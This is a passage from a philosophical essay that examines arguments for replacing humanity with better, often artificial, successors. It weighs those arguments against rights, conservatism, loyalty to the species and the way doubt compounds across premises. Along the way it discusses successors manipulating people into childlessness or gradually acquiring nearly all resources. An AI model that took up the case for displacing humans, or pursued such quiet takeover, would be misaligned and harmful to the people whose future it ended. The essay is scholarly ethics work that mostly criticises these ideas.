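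Anyone threatened with displacement could easily reject a principle that allowed it. A principle that let each person decide whether to have children would be much harder to reject, because the alternative is to make people have them. Contractualists can take seriously the heartbreak someone might feel at humanity's ending, but that heartbreak can hardly oblige another person to go through a pregnancy and bring up a child.

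Contractualism therefore permits humanity to end through free choices, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to end it. A defender of replacement could try to supply a reason by arguing that possible successors have a claim to exist. But possible humans would presumably have such a claim too, and the defender would have to explain why someone whose life would be worth 90 has a stronger claim to exist than someone whose life would be worth 50.

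This theory doesn't easily cover animals, because they can't accept or reject principles. If a trustee could object on behalf of farmed animals, the trustee would have a very strong case against factory farming. But once the factory farms had closed, those animals would gain nothing more from human extinction.

### Rights and the utilitarian replies

Rights are the most familiar reason why people may not do whatever produces the best overall outcome. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar gives the example of taking a healthy man's kidney by force, which would be wrong even if the patient who needed it would lose more without it than the man would lose by its removal. Displacing humanity would violate everyone's rights.

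Utilitarians judge acts by total well-being. In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described a "Replacement Argument", which purports to show that they can't object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people take their place. Knutsson (2017) gives a version called Suboptimal Earth, in which the replacements are genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines, and the future contains slightly more well-being as a result. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right. Most people will take this as a reason to doubt the theory.

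Knutsson describes three replies that utilitarians have given to smaller cases of this kind. The most practical is that killing is unlikely to be the best option in real life. This is surely true of displacement, since successors who forced eight billion people out of existence would probably not be the kind and wise beings people had hoped for. But the reply makes the wrongness of killing everyone depend on a calculation, and most people think it would be wrong even if the calculation slightly favored it.

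The philosopher R. M. Hare developed another reply, which is that people will do more good by sticking to firm rules, such as never killing innocent people, than by calculating the consequences each time. This is good advice, and a utilitarian who followed it would refuse to take part in displacement. But they would still have to think that displacement would have been right if it had worked, and that is the conclusion that bothered people.

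The remaining reply is to accept the implication and argue that it isn't so bad, or that rival theories have worse ones. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö does something like this for replacement, though not for killing. He imagines a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot, and thinks people should step down if wiser, more peaceful beings could live far better lives. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful and gradual change in mind. "Stepping down" can describe a person's decision not to have children, but not the removal of a family by someone else.

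Knutsson is more sympathetic to *negative utilitarianism*, on which only suffering counts, and thinks that killing is least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots a man who is about to murder someone. Creating a greater total of happiness doesn't seem to Knutsson a good enough reason to kill. Traditional and negative utilitarians can also disagree about whether replacement would be an improvement. If a vast population of successors had both more happiness and more suffering than humanity, a traditional utilitarian might favor them, while a negative utilitarian would prefer the humans.

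A defender of the argument from harm might say that humanity is more like the murderer than the victim, since it slaughters so many animals. But people may use force in defense of others only if it is necessary and directed at whoever poses the threat. Closing the slaughterhouses would stop the slaughter without ending humanity, and some people, such as babies and vegetarians, pose no threat to the animals.

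Consequentialists can fairly ask whether rights hold no matter what is at stake. Most people who believe in rights would let someone steal a car to prevent a massacre, and many would allow worse violations to save a whole city. But these exceptions involve saving someone from harm, and successors who don't exist are in no danger.

### Killing-extinction and dying-extinction

Benatar's distinction between two kinds of extinction is close to the one between displacement and childlessness. A species undergoes *killing-extinction* when something kills its members until none are left, and *dying-extinction* when its members die naturally and are not replaced. The two can overlap, for instance when hunters kill so many animals that the survivors can't produce enough young.

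Benatar sees two differences between them. Killing cuts lives short, which is usually bad for the one who dies, and a person who kills without proper justification also does wrong. This is compatible with his view that coming into existence is always a harm because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks that no life is worth starting but many are worth continuing.

Dying-extinction would still be hard on the last people, who would have nobody younger to look after them. Benatar adds that their hopes for the future would not be fulfilled. He therefore considers *phased extinction*, in which people keep having some children for a while so that fewer are left to suffer at the end.

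This proposal is uncomfortable for someone who thinks every birth is a serious harm. If a generation of 4 billion people were followed by others that each shrank by a quarter, about 12 billion more people would be born before the end. Benatar admits that phasing might increase the total harm. He also mentions the objection that it would treat the new people merely as a means of making older people's lives less bad. In any case, he thinks nobody can use it to justify having children today, because the population isn't falling nearly fast enough for the problem to arise.

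Successors would solve much of this problem, since they could do the farming and nursing. Some of the last humans' hopes might also survive, such as the hope that somebody would eventually cure a disease or finish a scientific theory. But Benatar thinks existence harms every being that can feel, so he should prefer successors that feel nothing. He might welcome unconscious machines caring for the last few humans, but that would defeat the purpose of Shiller's plan.

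Humanity could be forced into extinction without anyone being killed. Successors might buy up so much housing and farmland that people could no longer afford to have children. This would count as a dying-extinction, because everyone would live out a natural life, but people would not have consented to it.

### Who could decide for everyone

One person can decide not to have children, but it isn't clear who could make that decision for all of humanity. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit complains that people who want AI successors seldom ask who has the right to decide this, or what should happen if current humans refuse. Kulveit thinks that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to bring about a succession are therefore force and trickery.

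Unanimous consent would answer the complaint, but nobody could get it. If each of eight billion people had a 99.9999 percent chance of agreeing, about 8,000 would still refuse. Babies can't consent, and more than 100 million are born every year. Even that rate of agreement is unrealistic. Benatar, who would welcome human extinction, says that under current circumstances people will never reduce their numbers with the intention of dying out.

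A majority vote would be a poor substitute. Majorities can reasonably decide on a tax rate, because everyone has to live under the same tax law. But different couples can have different numbers of children, so those who lost the vote could fairly ask why it should bind them. People who want children would also probably win in the end. Benatar points out that in a democracy, people committed to having no children could never prevail in the long run against people committed to having them. Only the second group would raise new voters, although children don't always vote like their parents.

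Kulveit adds that current humans have no right to make such a decision for all potential future humans, or against the wishes of the ancestors who struggled to get everyone this far. The first objection assumes that people who may never exist have a claim on the living, which a person-affecting view denies. The second would also require most people to keep their ancestors' religion, since their ancestors wanted that too. Few people think a woman must have children because her great-grandmother hoped she would. A better reason for caution is that the living might change their minds after it was too late to reverse the decision.

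A voluntary replacement would also be hard to keep voluntary. Governments already try to influence how many children people have, mostly by encouraging them to have more. Benatar describes Japan's "Plus One Plan", which included a proposed ¥3.1 billion for matchmaking, with publicly funded parties, boat cruises and hiking trips for single people. Governments encourage births largely because they want more workers and taxpayers. If successors did the work and paid the taxes, that reason would disappear, and governments might begin to see human children as an expense. Pressure to have fewer children can become coercive, as it did under China's one-child policy, when officials fined parents and forced many women to have abortions.

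Persuasion is a harder case. If the successors offered excellent arguments for childlessness, and everyone understood and accepted them, the choice to have no children would be about as free as choices get. It would be less free if the successors flattered people, frightened them or kept them too entertained to start families. But, as with moral advice, people might not be able to tell which was happening.

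A voluntary replacement would have to leave land and resources for anyone who refused, and for their children and grandchildren. It would also have to let people who had agreed change their minds while they were still young enough to have children. If the successors met these conditions, humanity probably wouldn't die out, because the people who refused would go on having children.

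## Whether something is lost when better beings replace humans

Even if everyone freely chose childlessness and the successors flourished, many people would still feel that something had been lost. The argument for replacement doesn't easily explain this feeling, because it assumes, roughly, that nothing is lost when something better takes a human's place. But parents wouldn't want to swap their daughter for the girl next door, even if they learned that the girl was happier, cleverer and kinder.

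Several philosophers think humanity is more like the daughter than the banknote, because something would be lost even if the replacement were better. They give different reasons, and some are much stronger grounds against replacing humanity than others.

### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, supports a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He thinks people can care about a thing itself as well as about the value it contains. Someone can sensibly say they will value a thing until something better comes along, but it makes little sense to say they will cherish it until then. A collector who would happily give up a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso doesn't cherish the Tintoretto.

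Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material, and could now destroy it and reuse the material for an even more beautiful statue of Eve. Cohen would keep *David* because he thinks it has *particular value*, the value it has as the specific thing it is. Some things also have *personal value*, which comes from their relation to someone, as a wedding dress has for the bride who wore it. Cohen saw both kinds of value in humanity, since humans are valuable creatures and also "they are us".

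Cohen applied this even to human vices. If genetic engineers could eliminate envy, he wasn't sure he would want them to, because he suspected that bad traits are part of the package that people cherish. This is plausible for grumpiness and vanity, but not for cruelty to children. Cohen could agree, since he thought justice always takes priority over the conservative bias. He also wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity without staying exactly the same. The college is still All Souls after putting in plumbing and electricity, so humanity could presumably close its slaughterhouses without losing its identity either.

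It's less clear what existing thing would be lost. If people stopped having children, no existing person would be destroyed, since everyone now alive will die anyway. Pugh and colleagues point out that only particular people exist, not an abstraction called humanity, and that future people don't exist yet. Cohen's example of a college suggests an answer. The college continues as its fellows die and others take their places, but if it stopped electing fellows, the college itself would end when the last one died.

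Cohen never said how strong the bias should be. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post about an early draft, Harry (2007) quotes him asking readers not to expect an answer. In the earlier example based on Shiller's argument, the successors had 3.6 times the humans' total well-being, so existing value would have to count more than 3.6 times as much as new value to favor the humans. That weighting may be reasonable for a daughter, but few people would apply it to a sculpture, and it's hard to know which of the two humanity resembles.

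Oddly, the bias can also block a series of small improvements even when people would accept the same total improvement in one step. Suppose people have something worth 100 units, and the bias adds 10 to that. They would replace it with something worth 150, but not with something worth 105. If improvements came only in steps of 5, they would never take the first step, although ten steps would bring them to 150. Cohen could reply that ten replacements destroy ten things that people cherish instead of one. That seems right if destruction is a loss in itself. The reply also makes a long chain of successors, each slightly better than the last, look much worse than a single replacement.

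Skeptics think Cohen's examples have a simpler explanation, which is that people value things more when they already have them. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half of a group of students. The owners wanted about twice as much to part with a mug as the other students would pay for one. Nobody thinks the mugs became more valuable by changing hands, so people's reluctance to replace humanity may reflect the same bias.

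Another explanation is that a thing's history can give it value. Suppose Michelangelo had finished *Eve* an hour ago and then thought of an even better statue that would use the same material. Although both statues exist, Pugh and colleagues think the case for replacing *Eve* would be much stronger than the case for replacing *David*, which has been admired for five centuries. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) similarly argues that people who judge acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of value. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) instead gives the psychological explanation that people become attached to things that are part of their lives and that breaking an attachment hurts. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) finds that Cohen's own cases don't favor his view over more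 standard theories of value, but offers a different case that may.

The case for keeping humanity is strong if it rests on history, since humanity has some 300,000 years of it. Successors would begin with very little, although they might regard human history as their own, as Americans whose grandparents came from Korea may regard the Civil War as theirs. The case is weaker if it rests on attachment, because the reason to keep humanity would last only as long as somebody was attached to it. A generation that had stopped caring could die out without losing anything. Only Cohen's own version implies that humanity would be worth keeping even then, and it is the hardest to prove.

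### Loyalty to the species

Cohen's bias in favor of humans may just be prejudice. Peter Singer popularized the word *speciesism* for a bias toward the interests of one's own species and against those of others. According to *Science and Speciesism*, only a minority of ethicists have openly defended this bias. Shiller makes much the same charge when he compares attachment to one's species with favoritism toward one's race or sex.

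The British philosopher Bernard Williams was one of the minority who defended putting humans first, in an essay called "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016) explains and defends the essay in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams thought critics misunderstood what people mean when they put humans first. In his view, people need only believe that humans matter more *to humans*, not to the universe, which has no point of view. Critics usually want to base moral importance on some property other than species, such as self-awareness or rationality. But if those properties matter because people care about them, the same reason applies to being human, which people also care about.

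Williams also saw a difference between speciesism and racism. Racists usually defend themselves by falsely claiming that other races are less intelligent or less moral, whereas "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. Julian Savulescu replies that this is an accident, because a racist could just as well say "he's white" and give no further reason. Savulescu is right that the form of the reasoning doesn't distinguish speciesism from racism. Racism is wrong mainly because of what it does to its victims. By that standard, favoring humans may be harmless when someone rescues a child from a fire before a dog, and very bad when someone keeps hens in cages to save a few cents on eggs.

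A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, adds that Williams's critics don't need a cosmic point of view either, since a person who thinks an animal's pain matters as much as a human's is also judging from a human point of view. The notes also question why loyalty to the species should need no justification, when only some loyalties are admirable. These are good objections. Williams shows that people can favor humans without holding silly beliefs about the universe, but he doesn't show that they ought to.

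Williams then imagines that aliens wiser and better than humans arrive. They conclude that the universe would improve if they painlessly removed human prejudices and cultural peculiarities, or perhaps removed humans altogether. Williams suspects that people who care only about properties like rationality would have to help the aliens. He thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?", which Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes. He compares humans who resist to an ethnic group defending its way of life against a group that wants to absorb it. He recognizes how much violence such loyalties have caused, but thinks they can also give life a rich and particular character.

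Williams also warned against trying to improve humanity until it could justify itself to some higher authority. He thought that people who believe they have succeeded are deceiving themselves, and that people who see they never will may come to hate humanity. He found plenty to loathe about human beings, but added that "their sense of their ethical identity as a species is not one of them". His diagnosis is shrewd about some misanthropes, but a person can object to battery farms because of what they do to hens, without demanding that humanity justify itself.

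The alien case also differs from replacement in that the aliens are invaders, whereas humans would build their successors and could choose to make room for them. Loyalty gives a reason to resist only to people who feel it. Williams more or less accepted this in his other work, where he held that a person has a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from what they already care about. On that theory, an AI researcher who felt nothing for humanity as such, even after careful and imaginative reflection, would have no reason of loyalty to preserve it.

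Savulescu tries to show that species doesn't matter at all by imagining that people discover half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. Most of us would be astonished but would probably go on treating our silicon friends as before. Grau replies that this shows only that the biologist's idea of a species doesn't matter. He thinks the everyday idea of a human being does matter, and that the silicon friends would fit it. The reply is convincing, but it makes Williams's view less useful against artificial successors. If someone made of silicon can be human in the sense that counts, a successor that grew up among people and lived as they do might be too.

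Williams also argued against the idea of an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thought the observer would be in unbearable torment and would want to annihilate the planet. Singer answered that the observer should take on everyone's happiness as well. Grau doubts that this would console the observer much, and it probably wouldn't console any sane person. But it's possible to judge a total without feeling every part of it, as an accountant can add up a town's debts without feeling each debtor's despair. The observer's torment is a reason not to try to feel everything at once, but it doesn't show whether the total is good or bad.

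### Why people might need humanity to go on

Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, considers how much humanity's future matters to people alive today. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile and nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks most people would be deeply distressed in both cases, and that much of what they do would come to seem pointless. Few people, for example, would start research that might cure cancer in fifty years. He concludes that people depend on the survival of strangers who aren't born yet, in some ways even more than on their own survival.

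Scheffler's scenarios suggest a test for replacement, although he wasn't writing about it. Suppose that everyone is infertile and that kind, conscious machines will succeed us. A mathematician could still hope that somebody would read her proofs, and astronomers and perhaps composers could hope the same for their work. But a cancer researcher would lose most of her future patients, and a midwife would have no reason to train apprentices. So successors would preserve some of what people care about, but probably not the parts connected with bodies, families and places.

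How well successors met people's needs from the future would depend on who was alive. Someone who had worked beside artificial colleagues for forty years might find it comforting that they would finish the work. If everyone came to feel that way, Scheffler's scenarios would no longer count against replacement. The scenarios are good evidence of what most people now need from the future, but those needs can change.

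Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) depends less on how people feel. Frick contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that there should be as many happy lives as possible. The other is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something with final value is to sustain it. A person who values tigers in this way wants them to survive, but needn't want as many as the planet can hold.

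Frick's view defends humanity much better than the total view, which would favor happier successors. But Frick connects humanity's value with abilities such as language, reasoning, morality and art, and successors might have all of these. Still, two things can be valuable in the same way without either being a substitute for the other. If the last speakers of Welsh died and their grandchildren all spoke Spanish, the world would have lost something, even if Spanish were richer in every respect.

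However, Frick's argument doesn't rule out replacing most of humanity. Humanity could survive with a few million people, just as Welsh can survive with a few hundred thousand speakers. Shiller was willing to keep a token number of humans in small communities, and their survival would seem to preserve humanity's final value. Anyone who thinks that humanity shouldn't shrink from eight billion people to eight million needs a further reason.

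### Children and artificial heirs

Matthew Barnett, who thinks AIs with odd goals might still have morally valuable lives, objects that humanity already replaces itself. In about 120 years, everyone alive today will be dead, and other people with somewhat different values will be running the world. Barnett doesn't think it would be fine if everyone died, but since everyone will die either way, he doubts that being succeeded by AIs would be much worse, from an impartial point of view, than being succeeded by more humans.

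Critics reply that children share their parents' genes and culture, and therefore most of their values, whereas an AI might share almost none. They add that each generation has obligations to the next, partly because it inherited so much from the one before. Barnett answers that people will train the relevant AIs on human writing, so they won't be arbitrary minds.

Barnett is right that human values drift. If each generation kept 90 percent of its parents' values, 12 percent of today's values would be left after twenty generations, or about five centuries. Someone who objects to artificial successors only because their values would be different should also be fairly worried about the people of the 2500s. One reader of Rudolf Laine's essay on successionism accepts this and feels no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs.

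How fast values change seems to matter as well as how far. Latin turned into Italian slowly enough that children could always talk to their grandparents. If Roman officials had switched everyone to Chinese in a decade, far more would have been lost. When change is slow, each generation can decide what to pass on. This is a reason to prefer human children to machines that suddenly appear and take over, but a weaker reason to prefer them to artificial heirs who learned from people over several generations.

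The difference between children and other heirs doesn't seem to be biological. Adoptive parents don't regard their son as a substitute for a biological child, and a sperm donor with thirty biological children may never think of any of them as heirs. Love matters more, but it usually comes after the decision to have a child, so it can't settle which kind of child to have. Shared history has the same limitation, because an adopted boy becomes part of the family by growing up in it. A conscious artificial boy could presumably do so too, and it would be cruel to tell a couple who had raised him for twenty years that he wasn't really their son.

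So a family could have an artificial heir, but replacement would hand the whole world to successors, most of whom no human had raised. Adopting a boy from abroad doesn't give parents a reason to want the other children in town to disappear. Similarly, loving an artificial son would give parents a reason to protect him and find room for him, but not to end human families.

Laine thinks people don't need to win this argument. He thinks their goals need no further justification, and that they may continue their own line even if someone "proved" that something else would be better. People normally treat families this way, and don't expect a couple who want a baby to show that nobody else could make better use of the room.

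Another reader pointed out that the permission applies to everyone. The founders of AI companies also have goals, and so might the AIs, including the goal of taking over the universe. If all of them may pursue their goals without justifying them, the most powerful will get their way. Laine has a partial answer, because a right to keep one's own house doesn't include a right to take the neighbors'. But the reader adds that AIs could gradually acquire nearly everything without violating anyone's property rights. If that happened, Laine's permission to want a human future wouldn't help people get one.

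### Successors as a last resort

All these reasons for keeping humanity apply only if humanity can survive. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, believe that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should try to prevent extinction. But they suggest that if runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses made the Earth uninhabitable for humans, people should build humanoid robots to save part of what is valuable about humanity.

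In Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal, each robot would learn one person's memories, manners and tastes. They take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot imitate her dying daughter so well that it can take the daughter's place. There would be too few robots to copy everyone, so someone would have to choose whom to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça would leave much of the choosing to machine-learning algorithms, because people would never agree. An algorithm might produce an answer faster, but people who disagree about which traits are good will also disagree about which algorithm to trust.

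These robots probably wouldn't be conscious, and the bioethicist Walter Glannon asked in a commentary whether such beings could have any value. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that the robots could be witnesses to what humans had done, and might one day develop conscious machines or restart life from chemicals. The possibility of new conscious machines or new life is a good reason to build the robots, even if the chance is small. Their role as witnesses is a much weaker reason, because a witness that experiences nothing is not very different from a gravestone, although people do find some comfort in ordering gravestones.

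Glannon also asked whether the robots would be an entirely different kind of being from humans. Lavazza and Vilaça cite a study in which ChatGPT-4 behaved much like a typical person in games of trust and cooperation and in its answers to a personality questionnaire. This shows that machines can behave like people, but not that they have inner lives like people's, and doubt about their inner lives was the reason for doubting their value.

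The philosopher Alexandre Erler objected that people would do better to use AI to prevent extinction. Replying in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) agree that human survival comes first, and compare successors to an insurance policy in case efforts to prevent extinction fail. They add that they don't want to build successors in order to hasten the end of an imperfect humanity.

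This makes their proposal very different from Shiller's, even if the machines are identical. Successors that replace humanity have to be better than humanity, while successors that come after humanity only have to be better than whatever would otherwise be left. In the earlier example where failure was worth nothing, replacing humanity as it is made sense only if the chance of success was above one in three. If humans are doomed and the alternative is an empty planet, any chance of success is an improvement. Even if failure would be as bad as success would be good, a chance slightly above one half would be enough.

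Cohen and Williams would have no reason to object to successors of this kind. There would be no existing humanity left to preserve, and a loyal human might be glad that somebody would remember the species. Accepting such successors doesn't commit anyone to replacing humanity, just as buying fire insurance doesn't commit anyone to burning down the house. But people who came to think of the successors as an upgrade might put less effort into saving humanity, just as owners may become careless about fire when their houses are insured for more than they are worth.

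### Weighing well-being by connection

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has tried to turn the idea that people may favor their own into a formula. In *Eigenism*, he proposes that an agent should judge an outcome by taking each being's well-being, *w*, multiplying it by that being's connectedness to the agent, *c*, and adding up the results:

*S* = Σ *c* × *w*

Connectedness measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the agent's "pattern" (roughly, their memories, values, relationships and projects) another being carries. An egoist gives a weight of 1 to themselves and 0 to everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Hendrycks thinks the right weights are somewhere in between.

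Suppose a woman has ten close friends and relatives, each with a connectedness of 0.05 and a well-being of 60. Together they contribute 10 × 0.05 × 60 = 30 to her sum. A million distant successors each have a well-being of 90 but a connectedness of one ten-millionth, so they contribute 1,000,000 × 0.0000001 × 90 = 9. Ordinary addition would give the successors 90 million and her friends and relatives 600, but on this formula her friends and relatives count for more than three times as much as the successors.

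If the weights were fixed, four million successors would still outweigh her friends. Hendrycks avoids this with the credit-sharing rule mentioned earlier, under which each of a million beings who know the same language gets only a millionth of the credit for it. So adding beings who have only shared knowledge can't raise the group's combined weight above a fixed limit.

An appendix applies this to a community that considers adding a vast number of barely happy strangers. Suppose the members' connectedness adds up to 1 and each has a well-being of 60, so the community's sum is 60. Suppose also that 20 percent of its pattern is generic, such as its language and everyday knowledge, and that the strangers share only this part. If there are nine strangers for every member, they take nine-tenths of the generic credit, or 18 percent of the total. If each stranger has a well-being of 1, the sum falls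 to 0.82 × 60 + 0.18 × 1, or about 49. Hendrycks concludes that adding any number of them would be a loss.

That result depends on the strangers being barely happy. If they have a well-being of 90, like Shiller's successors, the same calculation gives about 65, and adding them is an improvement. If they replaced the members altogether, however, they would carry only the generic 20 percent of the pattern, for a sum of 0.2 × 90 = 18, and even a trillion of them would not raise it. So under this formula, replacing this community with strangers is a loss.

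The formula may not count against replacing the community with successors who know it well. If they had absorbed 80 percent of its pattern, their sum would be 0.8 × 90 = 72, more than the original 60. Hendrycks assumes that the replacements would share almost none of humanity's history, projects or relationships. But developers train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, and he wants AIs to form deep bonds with particular people. As AIs absorbed more of humanity's pattern in these ways, the formula would provide a weaker reason against replacement.

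Extreme happiness is also a problem for the formula. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than any human's. He thinks this would betray the city, because a mayor is a trustee for the community that exists, and most people would agree. But under the formula, an AI that carried even 1 percent of the city's pattern and was a thousand times as happy as the residents would contribute 0.01 × 60,000 = 600, ten times the residents' original sum. The mayor's duty to the residents explains much better than the formula why the sale would be wrong.

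Another appendix estimates the weights for a typical person. Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative, but they have startling consequences.

| Who | Weight of each | Weight of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Only child | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Close AI companion, if it can feel | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Parent | 0.026 | 0.051 |
| Best friend | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
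| 7.8 billion foreign strangers | 0.00000000000063 | 0.0049 |
| 3.9 trillion chickens and fish | less than a trillionth | 0.00036 |

A best friend counts for about four times as much as all 7.8 billion foreigners together. The family dog counts for about ten times as much as every chicken and fish on Earth, so most of the harm in the case against humanity counts for almost nothing. Hendrycks says people have additional reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone benefits from a society that discourages cruelty. That helps human strangers but does little for chickens, which can't take part in such a society. The AI companion ranks above a parent, so on this view an heir's shared history matters far more than its biology.

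Hendrycks presents the weights as justifying partiality, not just describing it. He argues that identity comes in degrees, so a person's concern for others should too, and that parents who save their own child are acting on an accurate view of their own identity. But someone could accept his account of identity and still ask why a stranger's pain should matter less because the two of them share less identity. Hendrycks admits that a utilitarian can use the same equation with equal weights. He prefers unequal weights largely because they fit what people already think about families, friends and strangers, so the weights can't be independent evidence that those views are right.

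The weights also measure the wrong thing in some cases. A woman may share twenty years of private history with a violent husband and nobody else, so his well-being would count heavily in her sum even after she had left him. She might reasonably care more about a kind stranger. Shared history often comes with love and gratitude, and these seem to provide most of the justification for partiality. If so, people who want to favor humanity over better successors have to explain what they love about it or owe to it, which they can't do by measuring how much information they share with it.

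## Why a chain of plausible steps can persuade and still fail

Each objection so far has been to a single premise. But a reader who found them all weak, and gave each of the five premises a 90 percent chance of being true, would still have some reason to doubt the conclusion.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose an argument has five premises, each 90 percent likely to be true, and learning whether one is true gives no clue about the others. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. If each premise is 80 percent likely, the chance falls to about 33 percent. So an argument can be more likely than not to contain a false premise even when a reader finds every premise very plausible.

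People tend to overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen. In the early 1970s the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of bets. They could draw one marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red and win if it was red. Or they could draw seven times from a bag in which 90 percent were red, putting the marble back each time, and win only if all seven were red. Most people preferred the seven draws, although these gave them a 48 percent chance of winning and the single draw gave them 50. Someone who accepts an argument because each of its five premises seems plausible may be making the same mistake.

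The premises of the argument for replacement aren't independent. Engineers who understood minds well enough to leave out cruelty would probably also know how to make lives happy, so the feasibility and comparison premises tend to be true together. But the same engineers might be able to remove cruelty from humans, which would make the fixity premise false. The table gives the chance that all five premises are true for different levels of confidence in each.

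| Confidence in each premise | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| 70% | 17% | 0% | 70% |

The chance that every premise is true is highest when the premises are all false in exactly the same circumstances, and lowest when no two could be false together. In the second case, five 10 percent chances of error add up to 50 percent. So a person who is 90 percent sure of each of five premises can be certain only that there is at least a 50 percent chance that all five are true.

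A conclusion can be true even if an argument for it fails. A detective's five-step case against the butler may be wrong about the footprint, and the butler may still be guilty. If the conclusion has a 20 percent chance of being true when the argument fails, the first reader should give it a probability of 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.2, or about 67 percent. Some defenders of replacement also need fewer steps. Faggella can do without the harm and fixity steps, which leaves three. If those three premises are independent and each is 90 percent likely, the probability that all are true is 73 percent.

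Multiplying probabilities is also easy to abuse. For a morning train to run on time, the driver has to turn up, the engine has to start, the signals have to work, the track has to be clear and the doors have to close. A skeptic who gave each step a 90 percent chance would conclude that the train is late about two days in five. That estimate is too low, since drivers nearly always turn up. Anyone who splits an argument into steps has to estimate the probability of each one honestly, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

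The harm step deserves a probability of about 99 percent. If each of the other four gets 70 percent, which seems generous, the chance that all five are true is about 24 percent. That is enough to justify a minor precaution, but much too low to justify an action nobody could undo, unless the possible gain is so large that the harm humans do hardly matters to the calculation.

### What "better" means at each step

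Multiplying the premises' probabilities makes sense only if the conclusion follows from them, which requires the important words to keep their meanings. For example, people should trust those who are good, but they shouldn't trust a good burglar, because "good" means moral in the first case and skilled in the second. Philosophers call this *equivocation*. It is harder to spot with "better", because that word always seems to mean roughly the same thing.

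In the abstract of his paper, Shiller writes of a "better world", of replacing our species with "something better", and of creatures with "better lives". Later he calls the successors "objectively preferable" to humans. A better life is good for whoever lives it, and a better world might be one with more such lives in it. But "something better" sounds like a ranking of the beings themselves, with humans below their successors.

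In the argument from human harm, the word "better" changes meaning more than once. At first it means *less harmful*, since the successors don't murder one another or run battery farms. This supports the conclusion that their world would contain less of that harm, which is also true of an empty planet.

By the comparison step, "better" has to mean something like *happier*, because otherwise there would be no reason to prefer successors to an empty planet. But beings can be harmless without being happy.

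The chain ends with the claim that the successors are *more deserving of the future* and that humans should make way for them. But being happy doesn't make anyone deserving. A lottery winner may be happier than a nurse, but that gives him no claim to her apartment. Being harmless is a more promising basis, since people do earn trust and gratitude by behaving well, but successors who don't exist yet haven't done anything to earn either. And if engineers made them incapable of cruelty, most of the credit for their kindness would belong to the engineers.

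Replacing "better" with the same phrase everywhere it occurs tests whether the argument uses the word consistently. A defender can pass this test by choosing "containing more well-being in total, counting animals". Human cruelty then matters because it makes its victims' lives worse. This version is consistent but has lost much of its emotional force, because it leaves out humanity's apparent guilt, which is what convinced some readers. A caged hen's suffering counts exactly as much as the same amount of suffering in a wild bird with a parasite, even though people are to blame for the hen's.

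The meaning of "us" can shift in a similar way. Shiller writes that choosing artificial children "will not harm us too much", where "us" means the people now alive, who could live out their lives in comfort. But when he writes about engineering "our own extinction", he means the extinction of the species. An outcome that does little harm to people now alive can still end the species, so a reader who doesn't distinguish the two may think the sacrifice is small for both.

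### Premises that nobody states

People also leave out whole premises, often because they seem too obvious to mention. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) measured how often this happens when people argue about AI. They studied nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast interviews with scientists, technologists and others, which often last two or three hours.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately read a summary of what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. Each model listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, labeled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a claim about causes or a value judgment, and noted whether the guest had stated it. The models looked for unstated premises by working out what the guest's reasoning would need to make sense. A third model, GPT-4.1, then compared the two lists and produced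 a final version.

This produced 1,943 conclusions. The typical argument had five premises, as does the argument for replacement. Guests left at least one premise unstated for 76 percent of the conclusions. They stated more than 90 percent of their facts and forecasts but left out 42.5 percent of their value judgments and nearly 40 percent of their definitions.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and concluded that fears of AI destroying humanity are unfounded speculation. His argument also depends on a premise he didn't state, that the claim that AI might destroy humanity is extraordinary. Most of the people he disagrees with would accept his stated premise but reject this one.

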